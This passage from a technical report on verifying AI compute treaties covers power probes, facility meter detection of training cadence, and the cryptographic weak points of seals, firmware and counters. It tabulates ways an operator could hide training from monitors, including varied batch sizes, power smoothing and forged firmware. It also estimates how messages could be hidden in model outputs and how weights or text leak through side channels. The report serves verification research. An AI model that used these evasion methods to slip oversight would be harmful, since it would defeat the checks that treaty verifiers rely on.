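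Kimpson instead proposes checking whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. The verifier first records the operator's own chip doing the permitted work, then flags anything that looks different. This method needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had judged that classifying work by its power draw would probably be difficult against a state, but more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could collect correctly labelled examples.

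The method flagged at least 99.9% of windows with hidden training. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raises an alarm when three of five successive windows are flagged. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted between five seconds and four minutes, and its median delay was three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, although the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time.

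The reference recordings are the weak point. If the operator trains a model while inspectors record the supposedly permitted work, the monitor learns to accept training. In one of Kimpson's tests, contamination of about 5% was enough to make the monitor miss an entire hidden training run, and permitted work caused no alarms that might have warned the verifier. Inspectors would need to control the chip during the recording and later run some training themselves to check that the monitor still detects it.

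An alarm from this monitor shows only that the work was undeclared, so an undeclared weather simulation would trigger one too. The test used a single model with 168 million weights, while real services run many models under changing loads. The verifier would have to record every permitted workload in advance, on several days, because with a reference from only one day, the monitor flagged 29% of honest decode on other days.

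### Other emissions

Chips also give off radio waves. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed an antenna near a graphics card that was running a language model with a billion weights. The signal showed clearly how many tokens the model had generated. They could also detect traces of individual weights from a metre away, through a pane of glass. An antenna might let a verifier measure inference without touching the server. But the experiment used one card, and a rack contains dozens of chips emitting at similar frequencies.

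Magnetic sensors work on the same principle as the coil. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study in which Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field of a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp cite another study that used magnetic signals to detect hidden cryptocurrency mining.

A chip's temperature changes more slowly than its power draw. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) found in *Energon* that temperature climbed gradually over two minutes of inference, and faster for larger models. A thermometer could help confirm that a chip is busy or switched off, but it probably couldn't distinguish the parts of a training step that lasts a second.

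### Secrets in the signal

The studies by Horvath and by Chaudhuri examined theft rather than verification, but they show why an operator might object to a probe. Chaudhuri and colleagues read a chip's power and temperature counters seven times a second, with an ordinary user's access. From these readings they identified a model's family with an average accuracy of over 89%, and its numbers of layers and attention heads every time. They were choosing from a known set of models, which is easier than describing a new one. Nvidia told them that customers with sensitive work should switch the counters off, but that wouldn't stop a probe from measuring the current in a cable.

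Users' text might also leak. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) reconstructed 91.2% of the tokens in short passages from a list of the chosen sub-networks. They started with a complete list and did not try to obtain one from a probe, though they consider power and radio signals a plausible source. A chip that served many users at once would mix their tokens in one signal, which should make the text much harder to recover.

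Stealing a whole model is further from being feasible. Horvath and colleagues needed two million recordings to find one weight from a metre away, and they assumed that they already knew the seven weights next to it. They say the long-range attack is not yet practical.

The simplest way to reduce the volume of data is to sample the power draw less often. Almost all of the useful signal in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings was below 20,000 cycles a second. When they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%. At two bytes per sample, this cuts the data from 1.7 terabytes per chip per day to 6.6 gigabytes.

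That rate may still be too high to protect text. The model in Nuriyev and Kulp's test has 24 layers, so at 100 tokens a second it would run through 2,400 layers a second, and the slower probe would take about 16 samples per layer. A rate of a few hundred samples a second would be safer. That might still be enough to detect training, because the parts of a training step differ most clearly below 200 cycles a second, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test rates that low.

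Another remedy is to analyse the signal on site and send out only the result. A device that reported "training" or "not training" every five seconds would send about two kilobytes a day, too little to contain much of a model or a conversation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that both sides use the same simple, openly published designs, take apart a random sample of the devices, and physically limit what they can transmit. The operator would still worry that the devices had hidden functions, and the verifier would still worry that their functions had been altered.

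Horvath and colleagues say that a metal enclosure would stop outsiders from picking up the leak at a distance, and the verifier could still clamp a probe to the cable. Nuriyev and Kulp also suggest adding dummy calculations to obscure the signal. This would be a poor choice under a treaty, because it could hide training from the verifier as well as text from outsiders.

### From one chip to a data centre

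The probe tests used one type of chip and models small enough to fit on a single chip. The largest had 21 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. Training across thousands of chips adds pauses for exchanging data. These pauses might make training easier to recognise, as they did in Rahman and Tajdari's servers of up to eight chips, but no one has tested this with a probe.

These tests used the plug-in card version of the H200, which has its own supply cable. Even on this card, the coil misses the current drawn through the slot. Many AI servers instead mount eight chips on a shared circuit board, without a separate cable for each, so the verifier would need sensors built into the board.

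A site with 20,000 chips would need 20,000 probes, and a worldwide system might need millions, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Probing a random sample would be cheaper, but the operator could see which chips had probes and train on the others. Inspectors would have to move the probes without warning, or fit every chip with a sealed box and keep secret which boxes were working. They could instead use one sensor per rack, but the errors would be larger. Kimpson did not test a probe on several chips at once.

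Even a perfect classifier could not check every rule. The draft treaty on superintelligence allows fine-tuning up to 10²³ operations, and a chip's power draw does not show whether it is fine-tuning a model legally or helping to train a forbidden one. The verifier could instead use compute accounting and add up the hours of training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) takes a related approach and calculates an upper limit on how much computation of any type a power trace could conceal. The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work.

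Probes would also miss reinforcement learning if the declared chips only generated attempts and an undeclared site computed the updates, because a chip that generates attempts draws current like any other chip doing inference.

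## Detecting training at a facility's power meter

The verifier can measure all the chips together with one meter on the site's main power supply, instead of fitting a probe to every chip. The verifier can add up the meter's readings to find how much energy the site used, or search them for the regular rise and fall in power that training causes.

### Energy as a bound on compute

A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) for 90 days uses 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second on about a kilowatt performs 4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. At that rate, the site could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold in California's SB 53.

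The number of operations per joule is the uncertain part of this calculation. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe a 150 MW site where Meta runs about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. They estimate that a site of this size gets 1.9 times as much computing from GB200s as from H100s. With GB200s, the same 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules could therefore power almost 6 × 10²⁶ operations.

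The energy per operation also varies on a single chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports measurements on Nvidia's A100 that range from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the 8-bit operations that use the least energy to 19.5 for the 32-bit operations that use the most. Even if the verifier knows the chip is using 16-bit numbers, an operation can use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The amount depends mostly on which numbers the chip multiplies, because multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors.

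An operator can use this uncertainty to hide extra work behind the work it declares. Suppose it declares that an A100 is doing 16-bit work at 42% of its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, which is the worst case for the verifier. An honest chip might draw anything from 144 to 287 watts for this, so if the declared work draws only 144, the operator has 143 watts to spare. The chip's overhead, the power it draws apart from any calculation, is uncertain by another 41 watts. Hidden 8-bit operations add as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so the spare 184 watts could power about 360 trillion of them a second, or 1.16 times the chip's entire 16-bit capacity. The chip also has time for them, because it is free 58% of the time and does 8-bit work twice as fast.

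This is an upper limit, which assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the operator at once. The researchers also built a real pair of jobs that used the same total energy, although one contained hidden work that reached 41% of the chip's capacity.

Under the most favourable assumptions, the verifier can lower the limit to 5.9% of capacity. To do this, it has to rerun the declared work on its own chips to measure the energy, and know the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran. It must also assume that each hidden operation uses as much energy as one in a real language model, and that the chip never cools down to its lowest idle power. Verifiers currently have no reliable way to determine the clock speed, and without it, rerunning the work barely helps. Even 5.9% of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would be about 1.8 × 10²⁵, or 18 times the draft treaty's cap. These figures come from the chip's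 own energy counter. A meter outside the building would also measure cooling and losses in the power supplies, which add uncertainty.

A very low total is more informative. At 0.51 picojoules each, 10²⁴ operations need at least 5.1 × 10¹¹ joules, or 100 kilowatts for 59 days. A hall of A100s that used less energy could not have broken the draft treaty's cap. The verifier would need a separate figure for each type of chip, but the method suits halls that are supposed to be off or nearly idle.

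### The iteration cadence

The pattern of power draw over time gives more information about the kind of work. In a large training run, all the chips draw much less power while they exchange updates, so the whole site's power draw falls and rises with every step, a rhythm called the iteration cadence.

Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) published a power recording from a large training job on H100 servers in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz). Choukse and colleagues report that power dips as often as once a second in some jobs and once every few tens of seconds in others. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues estimate in *EasyRider* (2026) that a job on 50,000 chips might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW while the chips exchange data. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training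 Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of about 67 MW for 100,000 H100s.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm. The rhythm is faint in a single chip: on one A100, which had no other chips to wait for, it changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. In a cluster, each chip's power drops much further while it waits for the others, and the drops coincide. If 10,000 chips work in step, their swings add up to 10,000 times the swing of one chip. Unrelated fluctuations in the same chips partly cancel, so they add up to only about 100 times the fluctuation of one chip.

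The cadence of training steps varies because every step waits for the slowest chip. An overheating chip, a congested network link or a busy CPU can slow a whole run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. Outdoor temperature can change the speed by another 1–2% over a day.

This drift defeats the obvious test, which is to calculate how strongly the power varies at each frequency over the whole recording and look for a sharp peak. A cadence that stays at 0.9 Hz for five minutes produces a tall peak because all its energy falls at that frequency, but if it drifts between 0.7 and 1.1 Hz, the same energy spreads over many frequencies and no peak rises far above the rest.

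### The Viterbi tracker

The detector of Kimpson and colleagues follows the cadence as it moves. The method comes from passive sonar, which listens for the hum of ships' engines, and from searches for gravitational waves. It has four steps:

1. *Spectrogram.* The program cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart.
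2. *Contrast map.* It divides each value by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A frequency 20 times as strong as the median gets a contrast of about 3, and one at the median gets 0. This keeps a general rise in activity from looking like a cadence.
3. *Best path.* It picks one frequency in each frame so as to collect as much contrast as possible, with a penalty for every jump between frequencies.
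4. *Threshold.* It reports training if the score of the best path is above a fixed value.

The score is

*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*j*, *k*(*j*)) − *λ* × Σ |*k*(*j*) − *k*(*j* − 1)| ]

Here *N* is the number of frames, and *k*(*j*) is the number of the path's frequency in frame *j*, counting up from the lowest frequency. *L*(*j*, *k*(*j*)) is the contrast at that point on the map, so the first sum is the total contrast along the path. The second sum counts the frequency steps the path moves from frame to frame. The penalty for each step, *λ*, is 1. "Max" means the program takes the path with the highest result, and dividing by *N* makes recordings of different lengths comparable.

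Suppose a recording has only three frames. The cadence is at 0.875 Hz in the first frame and at the next frequency, 0.9375 Hz, in the other two. The contrast is 3 at the cadence's frequency and 0.5 elsewhere. A path that follows the cadence has a total contrast of 3 + 3 + 3, minus a penalty of 1 for the step, which averages 8/3, or about 2.7, per frame. A path that stays at 0.875 Hz has a total of 3 + 0.5 + 0.5, which averages about 1.3. In a recording of inference, high-contrast points appear at scattered frequencies, so a path's average is lowered either by penalties for repeated jumps or by low contrast.

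With 23 frequencies and 36 frames, there are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. At each frame, it keeps only the best path that ends at each of the 23 frequencies, since a worse path to the same point can never overtake it. This takes fewer than 19,000 comparisons.

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91 because only 1% of recordings that contained no large training run scored higher.

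### Results on simulated sites

Companies keep their facility-scale power recordings private, so Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on simulated ones. The training part of the simulation uses a model that Ko and Zhu (2025) built to study grid stability in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Each simulated site has one large training run that takes 90% of the peak power, plus four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs. The large run has a cadence between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and its power falls by about 30% during each exchange. At an honest site, inference replaces the large run.

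The table shows how many of 200 training runs each test detected at a 1% false-alarm rate. The drift is the standard deviation of the cadence.

| Drift in cadence | Viterbi tracker | Fixed-frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | Not useful |

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. If a meter averages over a full second and the cadence is also about a second, every reading covers one complete cycle, so the rise and fall disappear and detection drops to 32%. Two readings a second are enough only because fast cycles show up as slower ones in the simulated meter's readings, and the tracker can still follow those. A meter that filters out fast cycles would need about 3.4 readings a second.

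The operator's existing instruments may be too slow. At Meta's site, the power supplies in the racks average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system records them only every few seconds. But a suitable meter would be simple. If it took 20 two-byte readings a second, it would produce 1.3 gigabytes of data a year, which an inspector could collect on a memory card. This would not require a cryptographic key, as long as seals or cameras protected the meter.

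### Eight ways to hide

Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator knows exactly how the tracker works, and simulated eight ways to disguise the large training run:

| Method | What the operator does | Most five-minute windows hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random pauses | Adds idle time of random length between steps | 24% |
| Wandering cadence | Adds pauses that make the cadence drift widely | 3% |
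| Varying the work | Processes a different amount of data in each step | 55% |
| Slipping | Shifts the start of each step but keeps the average pace | None |
| Relocation | Moves the cadence towards the edge of the searched band | None |
| Softer transitions | Makes power rise and fall gradually | None |
| Filling the dips | Raises power during the exchange | None |
| Dilution | Lowers the run's share of the site's power, to as little as 20% | None |

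Random pauses greatly lengthen a training run because the chips do no training while they wait. With the version that hid 24% of windows, the run took 2.6 times as long.

Varying the amount of work in each step doesn't slow the training run, because the chips never sit idle. A training step can process several small batches of text before it updates the weights, and the honest run in the simulation always processes eight. The disguised run draws a new number of batches for each step, so some steps are short and others very long. In the most extreme version, 11% of steps process 64 batches or more.

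A model learns less per example from very large steps, because averaging over more examples makes the gradient only slightly more accurate. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a model with 30 million weights. The extreme version needed 267% more data to reach the same error as undisguised training, which would stretch a 100-day run to a year. A second version, which kept the average at eight batches, hid more windows (73%) and needed only 93% more data. Adjusting the training settings lowered the extra data to 81%.

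A real verifier would watch for much longer than five minutes, and acting on every alarm would mean about three false ones a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive windows. For each window, they find *p*, the share of honest windows that score at least as high, and calculate 1/(2√*p*). A window in the top 1% gives at least 5, and a typical one gives 0.7. They multiply the results as the day goes on and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five top-1% windows in a row would be enough. At an honest site, ordinary windows keep lowering the product, so the chance of a false alarm should stay below 0.1% however long the verifier watches.

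With this test, the verifier took at most six hours to catch each run that used the extreme version. Of the runs that used the cheaper version, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. Almost all of the remaining 13% would probably never be caught, because their windows' scores were too close to those of inference for the product to grow.

The 87% may overstate how often the detector would catch an operator who knows how it works. It is an average over runs with different cadences, and runs between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz were the hardest to detect. If the cadences were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, about 80 of the 200 runs were in this harder range. If all 26 runs that escaped detection were among those 80, an operator who deliberately chose such a cadence would have about a one-in-three chance of escaping.

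The costs are also uncertain, because nobody has measured them on a model close to the size of today's largest, and other ways of varying the work might cost less.

### How realistic the simulation is

The simulated training is based on published measurements of chips and data centres, but Ko and Zhu could not check it against recordings from the newest sites. Its assumption that power falls by 30% during an exchange may be too cautious, since Jensen and colleagues describe a fall of about 80%, which would be easier to detect.

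The inference part of the simulation has weaker support. Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how serving software schedules requests, and chose the size of the fluctuations without measured data. They made inference noisy to give the tracker a hard test. A real site runs many copies of a model for different customers, and the copies' fluctuations should partly cancel. But real inference may also have regular patterns that the simulation leaves out. Some operators reserve groups of servers for reading prompts, and a company that evaluates a model on a million questions may send them in regular batches.

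Wang and colleagues have published measured power traces, including one of a model with 32 billion weights answering requests on a single H100. These traces could be used to test the simulation of one chip, but not of how the power draws of thousands of chips combine at a building's meter.

### Innocent loads with a rhythm

The tracker detects a regular cycle, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers, which use more features than the tracker, on five loads that train no model: a program that does all the work of training but discards each update, one that only calculates gradients, a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle, inference with requests arriving in regular waves, and an oscillating power controller. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of every load as training.

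No analysis of the meter's readings can separate two loads that draw power in exactly the same pattern. An alarm from the meter therefore cannot prove a violation, but it is a reason to investigate, for example by sending an inspector or rerunning the declared work.

Chips can also produce such a cycle by themselves. When the A100's load varied, its power management caused an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz, which is inside the band that the tracker searches. A verifier could list the known oscillations at each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with oscillations from their instruments. But an operator that knew the list could shift its training cycle to one of those frequencies.

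The small training runs and fine-tuning that the draft treaty permits would also set off the tracker. Like a probe on a single chip, the tracker can't distinguish a legal run from an illegal one, and total energy is too loose a bound to separate the two.

### Smoothing the load

A verifier can't treat smoothing equipment as evidence that an operator is hiding training, because removing these swings also protects the grid. Power stations cannot adjust their output within a second, and large regular swings can make a grid oscillate. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes recommendations that data centres be required to limit such swings before connecting to the grid.

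Smoothing a site's power draw takes little stored energy. Suppose a site alternates between drawing 100 MW for 0.65 seconds and 70 MW for 0.35 seconds, for an average of 89.5 MW. To keep the supply at that average, a battery has to provide 10.5 MW during the high phase, for a total of 6.8 million joules, or 1.9 kilowatt-hours. It recharges during the low phase. Most of the expense is in electronics that can handle the power and a battery that can survive 86,400 cycles a day.

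| Method | Where it works | Reported cost | Where a meter could still find the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler calculations | On the chip | Less than 3–5% of training speed, plus electricity | Nowhere, except for what the filler misses |
| Minimum power setting | On the chip | 10.5% more energy, in a simulation | Nowhere, except for what the setting leaves |
| Rack battery | In or beside the rack | $3,500 in parts per 10 kilowatts | Between the battery and the chips |
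| Site battery | At the grid connection | High, because the operator must buy it for peak power at the start | Anywhere inside the building |

Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype of the rack battery, which has been tested in the laboratory. It spreads sudden changes in power over 30 seconds or more and requires no change to the training software. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the parts for a prototype of this size at $3,500. At that price, the parts for a 100 MW site would cost $35 million, less than 1% of the roughly $4 billion that the site's 80,000 or so H100s would cost at the price in Rahman's simulation. Hiding training by varying the work would cost far more, because the operator would need 93% more computing.

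Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that suppresses only a narrow range of frequencies. When it removed 90–100% of the swing around 1.0–1.2 Hz, detection fell to 45–63%. They acknowledge that a battery large enough to flatten the load would hide training from a meter on the grid side, but they did not simulate one.

If a battery smooths the facility's power draw, the proposed solution is a second meter between the battery and the chips, where the power still rises and falls. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. One large battery at the edge of the site is easy to meter, but if the batteries are in the racks, the verifier needs a meter in each rack. Meta's site puts 36 chips in a rack, so its 83,000 chips would need about 2,300 meters. That is far fewer than one probe per chip, but the verifier would have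 to protect them all inside the operator's building.

A second meter does not help when the smoothing happens on the chip. Meta's engineers wrote a program that runs dummy calculations during gaps in training and yields the chip when training needs it. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the training pulses across a very large cluster and slowed training by less than 3%. Microsoft's version, which Choukse and colleagues call Firefly, slowed training by less than 5%.

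These reports are hard to reconcile with the simulation, in which filling the dips hid nothing. The tracker measures only how far a swing stands out from the other frequencies, not its absolute size, so it might detect a remnant too small to notice on a graph. Or the simulated filler may have been cruder than Meta's. Running the tracker on a recording from Meta's cluster would settle the question, but nobody has published such a test.

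Nvidia is also building power smoothing into its hardware. Operators of its GB200 chips can set a minimum power draw and limit how fast the draw changes. The highest minimum that Choukse and colleagues describe is 90% of the chip's rated power, and the chip can briefly exceed its rating by 10%, so even at that setting its draw can swing by up to a fifth of its rated power. The capacitors in the newer GB300 racks smooth only changes shorter than about 60 milliseconds, so they can't hide a one-second cycle.

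### Training outside the searched band

The tracker searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, or training steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Some training is slower. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 6.2 seconds per step, or 0.16 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives a range of one to ten seconds for training on H100s. Jensen and colleagues tested their battery with a recording they based on Microsoft's. The largest dips in their recording came about 22 seconds apart.

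Kimpson and colleagues leave such runs out of their tests. They argue that an operator who deliberately slowed the cadence would have to process more data in each step, which eventually makes learning less efficient. But judging by the Llama figure, a developer who isn't trying to evade detection may already be below the band. The tracker might still react to such a run, because a cycle with sharp drops at 0.16 Hz also produces weaker variation at multiples of that frequency, such as 0.32 and 0.48 Hz. The verifier could also search lower frequencies, but this would require longer frames, since 16 seconds cover fewer than three of Llama's steps. The tracker would then be slower to follow a drifting cadence.

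Low-communication training would also be harder to detect. Groups of chips that exchange updates only every 500 training steps don't have to stay synchronized between exchanges. If 100 groups each ran at their own pace, their power swings would partly cancel at the main meter, and the tracker would have to detect 100 weak cadences instead of a strong one. A cap on bandwidth between pods would push an operator towards this kind of training. The verifier could meter each pod's power supply separately, because the chips within a pod still compute and exchange updates together.

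## Where physical mechanisms still depend on cryptography

A power meter on a pod's supply cable measures something that software can't forge, but the verifier usually sees only a file of numbers. Those readings have passed through a sensor, a recorder and a network, and the operator could have changed them at any of these points. If a private key is the only protection against tampering at even one point, the evidence still depends on public-key cryptography, even though the measurement is physical.

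### From the sensor to the verifier's decision

Suppose a meter records a pod's power draw 20 times a second and sends the readings to the verifier's office in another country. The table lists eight steps at which the operator could interfere. The last column shows what would still stop an operator that had every private key, including the verifier's.

| Step | Possible forgery | Usual protection | Protection that survives |
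|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor identity | A laptop sends readings in the meter's name | The meter's signature | A shared key, or an inspector who recognises the meter |
| Firmware | An update makes the meter under-report | The manufacturer's signature | Firmware that nobody can update |
| Clock | The meter puts false dates on its readings | A signed time signal | The verifier's own clock |
| Storage | The operator rewrites old readings | A signature on each record | A seal, or a hash that the verifier already holds |
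| Transmission | The operator swaps the readings on the way | A connection set up with public keys | A shared key, or a courier |
| Reference data | The operator alters the recording of permitted work used for comparison | A signed download | A copy that the inspector carries |
| Archive | A forged report turns up with last year's date | An old signature | The verifier's own dated copy |
| Inspectors' credentials | A false order from head office cancels a visit | A signed message | A code word agreed in person |

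Firmware needs the most care, because it can falsify a reading before any other protection applies. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes two common safeguards. Secure boot makes a device run only firmware with the manufacturer's signature, and rollback protection makes it refuse old versions. An operator with the manufacturer's private key could sign a false version 9, and rollback protection would then stop the verifier from reinstalling the genuine version 8. Some designs require signatures from several parties, such as three governments out of five. This guards against the theft of one key, but if all five keys used the same signature scheme, a mathematical break in that scheme would expose them all. Attackers can also get past secure boot without a key, by disturbing the chip's supply voltage while it checks the signature.

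Falsifying a meter's clock can help the operator as much as falsifying its readings. If the meter accepts a forged time signal, it could record permitted work done in May under June dates, leaving June free for training. The verifier can prevent this by using its own clock to record when each reading arrives.

Hashes protect stored readings only if the verifier holds at least one hash. Suppose each day's file contains the hash of the previous day's file. An operator that alters the file for 1 March must also change every later file, which is easy because computing a hash requires no secret. But if an inspector wrote down the hash of the 31 March file during a visit, the hash of the altered 31 March file will not match it.

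### Remote seals and cameras

An electronic seal on a rack of switched-off chips might report every hour that its fibre loop is closed. If the seal signs these reports, an operator who has the seal's private key can open the rack and send forged reports from a laptop.

A shared key loaded by hand would prevent this. To rule out replays, the verifier sends the seal a new random number every hour, and the seal computes its tag from that number, the state of the loop and the key. A camera can tag its pictures in the same way. Both devices therefore need only a shared key, as long as they accept no signed updates.

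If a seal relies on a private key and the operator obtains that key, the seal's electronic log is no longer reliable, because the operator could have replaced the whole seal with a copy that contains the right key and a clean log. An inspector can still examine the loop and the seal's case, and a random pattern on the case, like the scratches inside a metal cap, would reveal the replacement. The verifier would then learn of an opening at the next visit instead of within the hour.

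### A bandwidth cap in signed firmware

Suppose a network card can carry 12.5 GB/s, but its firmware limits a pod's link to 1 MB/s. An operator that can sign firmware could remove the limit and have the card keep reporting 1 MB/s. Exchanging updates for a model with 671 billion weights would then take less than two minutes instead of 15.5 days.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that an attestation for a bandwidth cap has to establish that the monitor covers every link between servers and that nobody has tampered with its readings. A signature can support the claim about the readings, but only a search of the cables, which doesn't depend on any cryptographic key, can show that the monitor covers every link.

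Inspectors could also test the card by trying to send data faster than the cap allows. But an operator could write firmware that detects a test and enforces the cap only during it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars so that they wrongly passed emissions tests.

One way to avoid the signature is to build the hash of the approved firmware permanently into the card, which would then run nothing else. This needs only a hash, but fixing a bug would mean replacing every card. Inspectors could instead add a physically slow link between the card and the outside, so that altering the firmware would gain the operator almost nothing.

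### Counters on the chip

Chip counters give a verifier the fewest other ways to check the record if the cryptography fails, because an inspector can't observe the operations that a chip counted last month. In a typical design, a security module reads the counters and signs the totals. The company EQTY Lab is working on a more detailed record, in which keys in the processors sign a list of the software first loaded, and a session key signs any code or data loaded later. An operator who had the processors' keys could sign a complete record of work that the chip never did.

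In some designs, the module also copies the chip's memory at random times and stores a hash of each copy. At an audit, the operator must produce copies that match the hashes, along with the code and data that lead from each copy to the next. But if a signature is the verifier's only evidence that the hashes came from the declared chip, the operator could run a permitted job on another chip, send hashes from there, and pass the audit with that job's records.

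A shared key in each module would tie the hashes to the right chip again. Inspectors could supervise the loading of keys at the factory, but doing the same for 20,000 chips already in use would be much harder. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also warns that a plug-in module reads the chip's memory through several other components, which a sophisticated operator might be able to use to supply false data. The shared key would then authenticate that false data. Without trustworthy counters, the verifier could still use a power meter, but total energy sets only a loose limit on the amount of computation.

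### Signed power readings

An operator with a meter's private key could report 50 kilowatts for a pod that draws 100. The remote readings would be useless, but the meter would still measure the real current. An inspector who read the total on the meter's display would discover the fraud, unless the operator had also signed new firmware that falsified the display.

An inspector can also check meters against one another. If the meters on a hundred pods each show 50 kilowatts, the pods should draw 5 megawatts in total. If the main meter, which the inspector reads in person, shows 10 megawatts, cooling and other equipment are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

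A monthly total shows how much energy a pod used, but not whether its power rose and fell once a second. To look for this iteration cadence without a private key, the verifier needs the full power trace, either from a memory card that an inspector collects or over a link with a shared key.

### An inventory of signed identities

A verifier can count chips remotely by sending each one a random number and checking that it comes back signed. This requires a table of the chips' public keys, usually from the manufacturer. For agreements between several countries, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each party monitoring manufacturing publish its own table so that outsiders can compare the tables.

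Comparing tables would expose a false entry. But an operator that can calculate private keys from public ones could use the same tables to get every chip's private key. It could then use one computer to respond as all 20,000 chips and ship the chips themselves abroad.

Without cryptography, inspectors could still count the chips and time a test calculation on a sample, but they would lose the daily remote count and the easiest way to tell one chip from another. Electrical fingerprints or physically unclonable functions might replace the chips' signed identities, but there is still little evidence that they work on large numbers of AI chips.

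### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system in which the AI chips don't have to sign anything. The operator keeps a record of everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, and the verifier keeps only hashes of it. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a guarded room, where computers repeat the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, describes the recording device in more detail.

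The combined system works as follows:

1. *Isolation.* The chips have no connection to the outside except fibre links that pass through the recording device. Guards, cameras and sensors watch for other routes.
2. *Cleaning.* The device rewrites parts of each data packet that don't affect its content, such as port numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. This makes it harder to hide messages in the numbers or the timing.
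3. *Hashing.* The device computes a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. *Splitting.* A piece of fused glass fibre divides the light that carries the hashes, so both sides receive the same signal. Each side notes the arrival times on its own clock and stores the hashes. The operator also recomputes them, to confirm that the device is not leaking anything else.
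5. *Storage.* The operator keeps the traffic itself and a list of which work each hash belongs to.
6. *Challenge.* The verifier chooses hashes at random, perhaps months later, and the operator brings the matching data to the guarded room.
7. *Re-running.* At least three computers check the data against the hashes and repeat the calculation. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
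8. *Verdict.* The result leaves the room only if the computers agree. It can be as short as a list of the hashes that failed.

Suppose the device hashes packets in groups of 150, and each packet carries one token. A model gives one customer an answer of 120 tokens and the next an answer of 70. The first hash covers the whole of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks this hash, the operator has to supply both questions and both answers. The computers run the declared model on the questions, rebuild the 150 packets and hash them. If the operator had replaced one token with part of a secret message, the hashes would not match.

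An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a violation if one record in a thousand is false.

The recording device makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out, because all outgoing data has to match declared work. It doesn't stop the chips from doing hidden work, so Cankaya would add checks on how busy the chips were. Chips fully occupied with declared work have no capacity for anything else.

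Re-running has to reproduce the original answer exactly, which is difficult because chips round after every addition. If a chip kept only two significant digits, 10 + 0.4 + 0.4 would give 10 when added from left to right, but 11 when the two small numbers were added first. The order of additions in a real chip depends partly on how many requests it processes together, so the operator has to log this number, the software, and how it split the model between chips. Cankaya has demonstrated such a simulation for a model with 4 billion weights.

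A verifier that accepted small differences would let an operator hide messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

### Where hashes and signatures enter the system

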